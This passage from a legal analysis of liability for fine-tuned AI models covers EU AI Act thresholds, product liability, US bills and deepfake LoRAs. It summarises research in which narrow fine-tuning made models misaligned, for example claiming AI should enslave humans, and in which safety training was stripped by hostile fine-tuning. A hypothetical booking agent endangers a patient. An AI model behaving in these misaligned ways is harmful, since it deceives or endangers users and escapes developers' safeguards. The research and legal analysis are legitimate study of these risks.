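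| At what moment? | When Stability trained and released the model. | While the platform displayed the LoRAs and the pictures. | While the website answered prompts. |
| What turned on the answer? | Whether Stability itself had used the marks. | Liability for helping users to infringe. | Damages. The website was a direct infringer because its service produced the pictures. |

Neither Chinese ruling binds other courts, and both involved small sums. A company could treat 30,000 yuan as a running cost. The reasoning in the Hangzhou case matters more widely because much more harmful LoRAs than the Ultraman ones are available elsewhere, with labels that are just as easy to read.

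### What a repository can see

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, researchers at the University of Oxford, counted deepfake variants, meaning versions of an image model that somebody has fine-tuned to depict an identifiable real person. They identified these variants from metadata, the descriptive information attached to each file, without needing to generate any pictures. They analysed the metadata of thousands of models that anyone could download from Hugging Face and from Civitai, a site devoted largely to image models.

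"Deepfakes on Demand" identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them hosted on Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 per cent targeted women. The people depicted ranged from international celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the variants showed signs of being meant for making intimate images without consent. Most were built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, another open model. Making a LoRA of this kind, a small file that adapts the base model, takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

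The download figures do not show how many abusive images exist. Metadata does not show whether the person depicted consented, and the count would have missed files with misleading titles. But the method is better evidence of what a platform can know than the totals are. Three outsiders found the files by reading information that the repositories published. The companies that ran those sites had the same information, along with their own records of who had uploaded what. Their terms of service already prohibited such files.

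As the developer, Stability could stop its hosted service from drawing celebrities, but it could not stop a stranger from training the downloaded model on 20 photographs of a neighbour. Before release, it could have made such misuse somewhat harder by, for example, removing sexual images from the training data, as it tried to do for version 2.0. After release, the fine-tuner and the repository had most of the remaining control over misuse. The fine-tuner is the obvious wrongdoer but is often anonymous, so the repository is the party a victim can most easily find.

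Courts would judge the repository's knowledge differently. In the European Union, the study alone would probably not remove the repository's hosting exemption, because a total of 35,000 does not give it knowledge of any specific file. It would have that knowledge if a woman sent it the address of a LoRA bearing her name and explained that she had not consented. Under the Hangzhou court's reasoning, she might not need to write, because a court could find that the repository should have known about such files if it displayed them in a category for real people or recommended them on its home page.

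According to the Drupal founder's essay, a repository controls the information it shows about a model's origin, the security checks it runs on uploaded files, and who may download them. Those powers suggest fairly modest duties. A repository can record who uploaded a model and which base model it came from, act on notices, and search titles and tags for terms that its own rules forbid. A site that also promotes particular files, pays their makers or runs a generator has more information and influence, and courts could reasonably ask it to review what it promotes before anyone complains.

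Removing a LoRA has limited effect, since a user can keep a copy or train it again in 15 minutes. Removal would still matter to the person depicted, because most of the 15 million downloads presumably went to people who found downloading a finished file more convenient than making one.

Testing every upload would be a far heavier duty than reading its description. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025. Each can fail in many ways. If the software firm in the clinic example had posted its LoRA there, the page would have described an assistant for booking medical appointments. The repository could not have learned from that description how the model responds to a patient with chest pain.

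## Fine-tuning in EU law: the AI Act threshold and the Product Liability Directive

The software firm in the clinic example knows far more about its LoRA than a repository's operator could learn from the file's description. It chose the booking conversations, and it can test the result before selling it. Two European laws determine when someone who alters an existing product takes on its maker's responsibilities. The AI Act of 2024 is a safety law that regulators can enforce before anyone is hurt. The Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The two laws define "substantial modification" differently, and the AI LEAD Act, an American bill, has a third definition.

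### Becoming a provider under Article 25

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, which uses a system professionally, has fewer duties. The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

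Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name or trade mark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The modifier's knowledge of the danger is irrelevant to this test.

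The baseline is therefore the original assessment, which the original provider writes. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys software assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeding it attendance records and performance reviews and adding a feature that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the retailer only lowered the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings, which could change who gets hired without changing any code or training data. Schnurr points out that vendors can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment, since a broader one covers more later changes and leaves less reassessment to others.

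The baseline also fails when systems depend on each other. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The risk system's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, as its approved plan allows. The alarm system may then work less well, although nobody has changed it or made a substantial modification to either system.

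A company can change a system's purpose without training anything. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, even if a person checks the result. Schnurr is less sure whether a company becomes a provider when its staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

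The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but not appointment booking, so the clinic's agent is probably not high-risk. If the clinic had told it to decide which patients needed urgent care, the clinic would probably have become its provider. Nobody gave that instruction, but the agent in effect decided that a woman with a tight chest could wait three weeks. Schnurr considers the purpose rule ill-suited to agents because their effective purpose can emerge from their own behaviour without anyone choosing it.

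### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended these rules in July 2026. The high-risk duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). For AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Council final green light on AI Omnibus* by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. Article 25 will have little practical effect on high-risk systems until those dates. In June, the Commission was still drafting its guidelines on substantial modification.

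The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes the original provider's duties to a company that replaces it. The original provider still ceases to be the provider of that particular system, but it must give the new one adequate technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". This is sensible because knowledge and control often belong to different parties, and the company that now controls the system receives the knowledge from the original provider.

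The duty has two weaknesses. It covers only limitations the original provider knows about, so a developer that never tested its model on medical messages has nothing to report about them. It also does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, so a provider can avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms.

A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models. A developer that publishes an open-source general-purpose model may therefore owe help to companies it does not know.

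The same regulation bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not market a system designed for this, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The legislators explain in recital 12 that providers with effective control, for instance through a web interface, could follow up and report misuse. A provider's duties when users circumvent its safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, including whether as open source.

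This use of the control test is more careful than most because it depends on what each provider can still do. However, the regulation does not settle whether a "significant technical modification" includes making one of the deepfake variants that the Oxford researchers counted, which anyone can do in about 15 minutes. If it does, the developer of the base model may not be covered, although a company that built a service around the variant would be.

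### One third of the original compute

Article 25 concerns systems, while general-purpose models, such as the one the clinic's developer published, have separate rules. The Act doesn't specify when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the altered model. The European Commission tried to fill this gap with guidance, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

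Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and then by six, because each parameter takes two operations per token to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it.

Suppose the developer trained a model of 70 billion parameters with 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The software firm has 5,000 booking conversations of about 500 tokens each and trains on them four times, which makes 10 million tokens:

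6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is roughly a millionth of the threshold. Training a LoRA takes somewhat less compute, because the original weights stay fixed. The firm would need to train on almost 8 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

A fine-tuner that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is again a third of 10²⁵. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³, and the firm would still fall short by a factor of almost 8,000.

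The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet its test and called it forward-looking. Modifications could well come to require more compute. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training, meaning everything after the first long training run, took 40 per cent of the compute for OpenAI's o1 model. But OpenAI was working on its own model, and a small firm that adapts somebody else's will stay far below the one-third threshold for the foreseeable future.

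Even a company that crosses the threshold takes on limited duties if the model poses no systemic risk. It must document its modification, have a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of the new version. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change those risks.

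Below the threshold, the firm can still be the provider of the booking system, with a duty to ensure that patients know they are dealing with an AI, but it has no duty to assess the altered model. Hacker and Holweg give an example of how this could go wrong, in which someone fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, neither the developer nor the fine-tuner would have to assess the resulting chatbot.

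### Small changes with large effects

The Commission treats the amount of compute used in a modification as a proxy for how far the model's behaviour has changed. The best-known evidence against that proxy comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises in which each answer contained a security flaw that was not disclosed to the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for example asserting that AI should enslave humans or offering dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

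In one control experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class, and the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did a model fine-tuned on secure code. The harmful and harmless versions took about the same amount of compute, so no compute threshold could separate them.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with small LoRAs in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). One training set consisted of bad medical advice, and some of the models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time.

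These results don't predict what would happen to the booking agent, because the researchers trained on deliberately harmful examples and the firm's conversations were ordinary. Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training is closer to the firm's situation. Together, the findings make it hard to defend the assumption that small modifications have only minor effects, which Hacker and Holweg call "technically incorrect". The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) expects compute to become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning and distillation (training one model to imitate another) improve. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, the threshold may miss modifications that change behaviour and risk using little compute.

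Compute is also a poor measure of control. The firm had complete control over its training examples but used very little compute to train on them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should follow control and foreseeability, among other principles, and sees this reflected in the Act's lighter treatment of open models, whose developers give up control over later use. That explanation is doubtful. The Commission justifies the lighter rules on the grounds that openness promotes research and makes models more transparent. These lighter rules mostly spare developers paperwork, and they don't apply to models with systemic risk.

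A developer can also keep some influence over what others do with its weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the data before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had often failed within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of such text, and they showed no observed loss of unrelated abilities. By the formula above, that attack took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, far less than one per cent of those used in the models' original training.

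The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering also withholds knowledge, so it would not help with chest pain, where a model needs medical knowledge to respond safely. For some dangers, though, a developer can decide before release how much effort a later fine-tuner will need. This gives the developer some control over other people's modifications, which a threshold based only on the fine-tuner's compute does not take into account.

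### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add what they call consequence scanning, a structured review of how the modification could harm people. A fine-tuner would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review revealed major risks. Under their proposal, changing a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) or connecting a model to a company's ordinary documents would normally count as minor. Training on biased data or deliberately removing a model's safeguards by altering its parameters would count as substantial, however little compute it took.

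This is better than compute alone, but it relies on the fine-tuner to anticipate the relevant danger. The booking firm might list double bookings and privacy breaches and never think of a heart attack. Testing the model's behaviour would probably work better. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, discusses measuring how a modified model's capabilities or individual answers differ from the original's, or estimating the difference from the data and compute used. It found a threshold difficult to set with either approach and recommended empirical studies.

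One advantage of the Commission's rule is that companies can apply it quickly. Regulators could not review a risk assessment for every model on Hugging Face. A high threshold is easier to accept if people injured because of a small modification can still obtain compensation, which is the purpose of the Product Liability Directive.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly includes software, ending a long dispute about whether the old rules did. People can claim compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that the owner never uses for work. A product is defective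 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state misses that date, an injured person cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, because directives bind states. A court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

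A software firm that sells a product under its own name is a manufacturer, however little it changed the model inside. The booking firm is therefore liable for defects in the whole agent, including any inherited from the base model, whether or not it passes a modification test. The debate about thresholds therefore matters less for compensation than it first appears.

Substantial modification matters for someone who alters a product that another company has already sold. Suppose the clinic hires a consultant to retrain the agent after buying it. Under Article 8(2), the consultant becomes a manufacturer if the modification is substantial and made outside the original manufacturer's control, and the consultant then supplies the altered product. The consultant is not liable for defects in parts that the modification did not affect. That limit is much harder to apply to a LoRA, which can influence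 every answer a model gives, than to a bicycle with a new motor.

The directive uses product safety law's threshold for a substantial modification where one exists. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act supplies the threshold, so that a new provider under the Act is automatically a new manufacturer under the directive. They consider this simpler and more coherent.

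If courts adopted the Commission's one-third threshold, hardly any fine-tuner would become a manufacturer under Article 8(2) of the Product Liability Directive. The Commission wrote that threshold to decide who must document a general-purpose model, and a court could reasonably conclude that it has no bearing on who must compensate an injured patient. The directive's fallback definition is based on risk, so it would cover a small modification that made a model dangerous.

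### The developer's component and its continuing control

A base model is also a component of the booking agent. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the developer is liable alongside the firm. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the firm's design of the agent or the firm's instructions.

The directive excludes free and open-source software only if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company might not qualify for this exclusion if it gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service, or if its licence restricts what people can do with the model. A firm that builds an exempt model into a commercial product remains liable for the model's defects, so the patient could still claim compensation, but only from that firm.

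For developers within the directive's scope, liability depends heavily on whether a product remains within the "manufacturer's control". It does if the manufacturer can supply updates, or authorises or consents to someone else's modification. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. While it retains control, it cannot use that defence for defects caused by the product's software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification.

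A company that hosts its model clearly keeps this kind of control, but it is less clear whether a developer that releases open weights does. The developer cannot change the clinic's copy, but it can publish a corrected version, and a court might consider that an ability to supply updates. The legislators did not intend to make a manufacturer liable merely because a customer failed to install an update. If publishing a corrected version does count, a developer that learned about the chest pain problem would have to publish one, and the software firm would then have to retrain its LoRA and pass on the result.

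No court has yet decided whether an open licence, which permits anyone to modify the model, counts as consent. If it does, every fine-tuning happens within the developer's control, and the developer would be responsible for dangerous variants made by strangers, who would escape Article 8(2). According to a recital, merely making an integration technically possible, or not prohibiting it, does not amount to consent. A licence goes further than that, but it is still general permission, given without knowledge of any particular modification. Courts will probably require something more specific, such as the developer approving a partner firm's product.

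### Proof, defences and shared liability

The patient must prove that the agent was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused her injury. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.

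The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. Hacker and Holweg call this a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof. That slightly overstates it, because the claimant must first show likelihood and the defendant can rebut the presumption.

The defendants could object that the agent gave the patient information, and that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Krone* that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. But the patient is complaining about how the software handled her message, so the comparison with a printed column seems weak.

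A more serious defence is that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect before the product left the manufacturer's control. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The Court of Justice held under the old directive that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, which is a demanding form of constructive knowledge. A firm cannot rely on never having read that fine-tuning can weaken safety training, because researchers had published that finding by 2023. It also could not easily claim that the booking fault was undiscoverable, because twenty test messages would probably have revealed it.

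Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the original and modified models to divide responsibility between the developer and the firm. Suppose testers send each model 1,000 messages about chest pain. If the base model offers a routine appointment in 5 cases and the modified one in 400, the fine-tuning probably caused the problem. If the figures are 300 and 400, both companies may be liable. Hacker and Holweg also suggest a voluntary repository that would preserve original versions for such comparisons. The comparison is easier with open weights, because copies of the original survive and the patient's own expert can test one, whereas a company that hosts its model may have retired the relevant version.

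However, the comparison could be unfair to the fine-tuner. A base model might pass every test and still lose its safeguards as soon as somebody trains it on harmless text. Fine-tuning is a foreseeable use of open weights, so that fragility could itself be a defect in the base model. This argument will get stronger as developers learn to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning, because a court can then ask why a developer did not use them. Hacker and Holweg accept that tort law can require safeguards against foreseeable alteration, but their test would also have to include fine-tuning the base model on neutral data and retesting it.

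Companies that are liable under the directive for the same harm are jointly and severally liable to the patient, and national law determines how they share the loss. A small software company can agree in advance with a manufacturer using its component that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement, which may leave the manufacturer with the whole loss. If the clinic's carelessness also contributed to the harm, the manufacturers still owe her the same amount, but they may be able to recover part of it from the clinic. The clinic's own liability depends on national medical and negligence law, unless it altered or sold the agent in a way that makes it a manufacturer too.

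The laws give different answers to the four questions about the booking firm:

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, general-purpose models | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented the harm, and how? | Whoever branded the system, substantially modified it or changed its purpose. | The original developer, unless a modifier used over a third of the original compute. | Manufacturers of the agent and its components, through design, testing and updates. |
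| Who knew, or should have known? | Knowledge does not decide who is the provider. | The modifier's knowledge does not affect the compute test. | Nobody's awareness matters, but a defect that science could not reveal is a defence. |
| At what moment? | When someone makes the change, compared with the first assessment. | When someone modifies the model. | When the product reaches the market, or later while the manufacturer keeps control. |
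| What turns on the answer? | Who must carry out the high-risk safety duties. | Who must document the altered model and, for some models, assess systemic risk. | Who must compensate an injured person. |

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, damage to reputation or purely financial losses. A woman depicted in a deepfake may have no claim under it unless she can show medically recognised psychological harm. For other injuries she must rely on national tort law, where she usually has to prove fault.

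The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing harm. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. In certain cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's proven fault caused what the system did or failed to do. For systems that were not high-risk, this second presumption would have applied only if proving the link would have been excessively difficult for the claimant.

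The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Hacker and Holweg suggest that this was a hasty attempt at simplification, and they want lawmakers to revive the proposal. They expect claimants to struggle most where several companies contributed to a system.

The patient loses little in her claim against the software firm, because the Product Liability Directive already provides for disclosure and presumptions, but she loses more in a claim against the clinic. Even if she proves that the clinic carelessly gave the agent no way to contact a nurse, she might still have to prove that the agent would have contacted one. The proposal could have relieved her of proving that, though not of proving the carelessness.

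Meanwhile, national law continues to develop. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it learned that its autocomplete suggestions were violating someone's rights. Citing this judgment, Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar duties to companies that fine-tune generative models. They also argue that breaching the AI Act can support a damages claim in some countries. If they are right, the compute threshold would affect compensation in those countries after all, because a fine-tuner below it has fewer duties to breach.

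### Zhang's capability reconfiguration

Zhang (2026) argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning is more than another way of using a model, because it reconfigures the model's capabilities by changing the limits of its behaviour, its risks and its suitability for a particular setting. Zhang would therefore assign liability according to who can control that change. The fine-tuner would have a duty of care throughout the process, a separate liability for its data, and duties to disclose risks and keep records. It would also be responsible for any objectively foreseeable expansion of capabilities.

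The proposal fits the booking firm well, regardless of how much compute the firm used. The firm controlled the training examples, and its records would show that every conversation ended in an appointment. If the firm had told the clinic that the agent had never been tested on symptoms, the clinic would have had a reason to involve a nurse.

Zhang sees the AI Act's substantial modification rules as a move in this direction. For general-purpose models the move is very small, since the Commission's threshold excludes nearly all the fine-tuning she has in mind. The Product Liability Directive comes closer in practice, because it makes the firm liable for the product it sells whether or not anyone describes its work as reconfiguration.

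Emergent misalignment is a harder case because a careful fine-tuner has had reason to know since 2025 that narrow training can alter a model's behaviour elsewhere, but usually cannot predict where. If Zhang's foreseeability standard requires the particular harm to be predictable, the fine-tuner escapes liability in the very cases that most distinguish fine-tuning from ordinary use. If a general risk is enough, the fine-tuner becomes liable for almost anything the model does. European judges faced a similar choice between general and specific awareness in *YouTube and Cyando*. A workable middle course would hold the fine-tuner responsible for whatever a reasonable set of tests would have revealed, including tests outside the model's intended task.

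Instructions can also reconfigure a system. The clinic told its agent to keep the calendar full, which may have done as much as the training examples to make it offer an appointment. A rule triggered by training would not cover that instruction, but Hacker and Holweg's review of consequences could.

Holding the fine-tuner responsible should not automatically reduce the developer's responsibility, because the developer would then have less reason to pay for safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Joint liability avoids that problem when both companies are known and solvent. But many people who make deepfake LoRAs are neither, and a duty to keep records does little against someone who uploads a file under a false name.

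## The AI LEAD Act and rival US liability bills

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) proposed the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, or AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let the people they harm sue in federal court. Congress has not passed the bill. Joint liability helps an injured person only if a court can reach at least one responsible company that can pay. Under the bill, the deployer would be liable in the developer's place when nobody can make the developer pay. Rival proposals would make some developers pay even without proof of a defect and give others immunity for publishing details of their models.

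### Four claims against a developer

The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system broadly enough to cover most software that helps people make decisions. It has no minimum size and no exception for open source. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, whether for their own use or somebody else's. Section 101 would make a developer liable for harm on any of four grounds:

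- It designed the system carelessly. The claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- It was careless about instructions or warnings.
- It made a specific promise about the system (an express warranty), and the system did not live up to it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

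The fourth ground is strict liability. A developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care", though the claimant would still have to prove that the system was defective. The requirement to show an alternative design refers only to the first ground, so a literal reading could make strict liability easier to establish than carelessness. Courts would probably still want to compare the model with a safer one, because it is hard to call a design defective without something to measure it against.

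The law firm Leake & Andersson traces part of the bill to a model act on product liability from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts bills for state legislators (*Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) points out that the bill has no separate claim for a manufacturing defect, which is a fault that makes an individual item differ from its design. The omission probably matters little for AI, because every downloaded copy of a model is the same.

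The bill covers distribution as well as sale, so the clinic's patient would not have to persuade a court that a free download is a product, which was one of her difficulties under the theories in *Garcia*. It also covers financial, reputational and emotional harm, so a woman depicted in a deepfake would have a claim against whoever trained the LoRA, if she could identify them.

### When a licence keeps responsibility upstream

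The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system. Section 102 makes a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use and thereby causes the harm.

A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated when the product left its control. A change that only reduces risk does not count. EU product liability law similarly depends on what the original manufacturer foresaw, but it also requires the change to affect the hazard.

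Most fine-tuning of open weights would fail this test. If a model's licence permits fine-tuning, the developer has authorised it. Forbidding medical fine-tuning in the licence would not help the developer much if it could reasonably anticipate that clinics and their suppliers would do it anyway. The same applies to removing a model's safety training. As a dangerous modification becomes more common, it becomes easier to anticipate and so less likely to count as substantial.

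This matters to developers because they are not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. If the modification was authorised, they lose that defence, but the claimant must still prove that the original model was defective when released. If the booking conversations created the fault, the developer could argue that its original model was sound. The patient could reply, as in the EU, that safeguards too fragile to survive ordinary fine-tuning are themselves a defect.

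The bill's definition of design includes fine-tuning and selecting training data, and anyone who designs a system is a developer. The software firm in the clinic example would therefore be a developer of the booking agent, whether or not it had substantially modified the base model. An open licence would leave both the original developer and the firm exposed to lawsuits.

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters, for its own staff, is harder to classify. As a deployer making an authorised change, it is not liable under section 102. But fine-tuning is design, so the hospital also appears to be a developer under section 101. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a section-by-section summary of the bill, mentions only substantial modification and intentional misuse as grounds for treating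 a deployer as a developer. That suggests the sponsors meant to exempt the hospital from developer liability, but a court would start with the text of the bill.

Section 102 has a more serious gap for deployers that know of a danger. Suppose a nurse tells the clinic's manager that the agent has offered a routine appointment to a man with chest pain, and the manager does nothing. The clinic now has actual knowledge of the fault and could switch the agent off within minutes. But it has not modified the agent and is using it as the seller intended, so section 102 would not make it liable. A neutral website host in the EU would lose its exemption in much the same position.

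### Knowledge at the moment of release

A claimant who sues over missing warnings must prove what the developer knew, or should have foreseen given the science of the time, when the product left its control. For open weights, that is presumably when they are published. The researcher's letter about chest pain reached the clinic's developer after that, so it would not support a failure-to-warn claim. It could still help the patient under strict liability, as evidence that the model was defective from the start.

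It is less obvious when a hosted model leaves its developer's control. The developer can change the model between answers, so a court might decide that the model never leaves the developer's control and that the letter counts from the day it arrives.

The distinction makes sense for repairs, since only the host can still fix every copy, but less sense for warnings. A developer that has published its weights can post a notice on the download page with almost no effort, and the bill gives it no reason to. Many US states already require manufacturers to warn customers about some dangers they discover after a sale. Section 304 would allow states to keep protections stronger than the bill's, so that duty would probably remain in force.

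The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened before enactment. A developer could therefore be strictly liable for a model it had published years earlier and could no longer change. Such liability is hard to justify as an incentive, because the developer can no longer test the model before release, but it would still compensate people the model injured.

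### The clinic with a solvent developer and with an unreachable one

Suppose the base model caused the clinic's problem and its developer is a solvent American company. The patient sues the model's developer, the software firm and the clinic under the bill. She argues that the model's developer released a defective model and that the firm, as a developer of the finished agent, sold the clinic a defective product. The clinic asks to be dismissed from the case.

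Section 302 requires the court to dismiss the clinic from the case, even though the clinic never gave the agent a way to contact a nurse. The developer is a party to the case, the court has jurisdiction over it, and it can pay any likely judgment. The clinic is not liable under section 102 because it told the agent to keep the calendar full, which is what the product was for.

The patient could probably still sue the clinic for negligence under state law. The dismissal rule covers only claims brought under the bill, and the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

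Suppose the developer is a foreign company with no presence or assets in the United States. Section 302 allows the court to hold the clinic liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The clinic could have to pay for choices about training data that it never saw and could not have changed. It may recover the money and its legal costs from the developer, but that right is worth little if no American court can reach the developer.

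The software firm's involvement might spare the clinic from liability. Section 302 refers to "the developer" as if every product had only one. If the firm counts as the developer of the booking agent, and it can pay, the clinic can leave the case as before. If the court regards the foreign company as the developer and the firm as another deployer, the firm and the clinic could both be held liable in the foreign company's place. Treating the firm as the developer fits the bill's definitions better, and it places the loss on a company that could have tested the agent for all its customers. The clinic would face a much greater risk of liability if it had downloaded the weights and built the agent itself.

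The clinic behaves the same way in both versions. Its liability under section 302 depends on whether someone else can pay, not on what it knew or could control. Many states have similar rules for shops that sell faulty goods. A reasonable argument for them is that the injured person would otherwise get nothing, and the shop at least chose its supplier. A deployer that might have to pay in its supplier's place has good reason to ask about insurance before it buys.

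But a patient may sue up to four years after she discovers the harm and its cause, and a clinic cannot easily predict whether a software company will still be solvent then. Judges would also struggle, because they would have to estimate the damages and the developer's finances before deciding whether to release the clinic.

Title IV of the bill would reduce the number of developers that plaintiffs cannot reach. A foreign developer would have to appoint a permanent resident of the United States to receive legal papers, and the Attorney General would publish a register of these agents, which a clinic could check before choosing a model. A developer that appointed nobody could not legally deploy its system in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the ban. This would work reasonably well against a hosted service but would do little about weights that Americans had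 already downloaded. The agent also might not have the money to pay a judgment.

The bill is also unclear about how two responsible companies would share the loss. Section 302 makes them jointly and severally liable, but only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". If each owes only its own portion, the patient bears the share of a company that cannot pay, which joint and several liability normally prevents.

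### Liability without proof of a defect

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in October 2026, according to her office. The draft would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI agents to sue the agents' developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The clinic's patient would be a third party because the clinic used the agent and she only wrote to it. How much the draft would help her depends on which company counts as the agent's developer.

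Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, describes the gap that such a law could fill. An agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main American hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act is a narrower response to the hacking problem.

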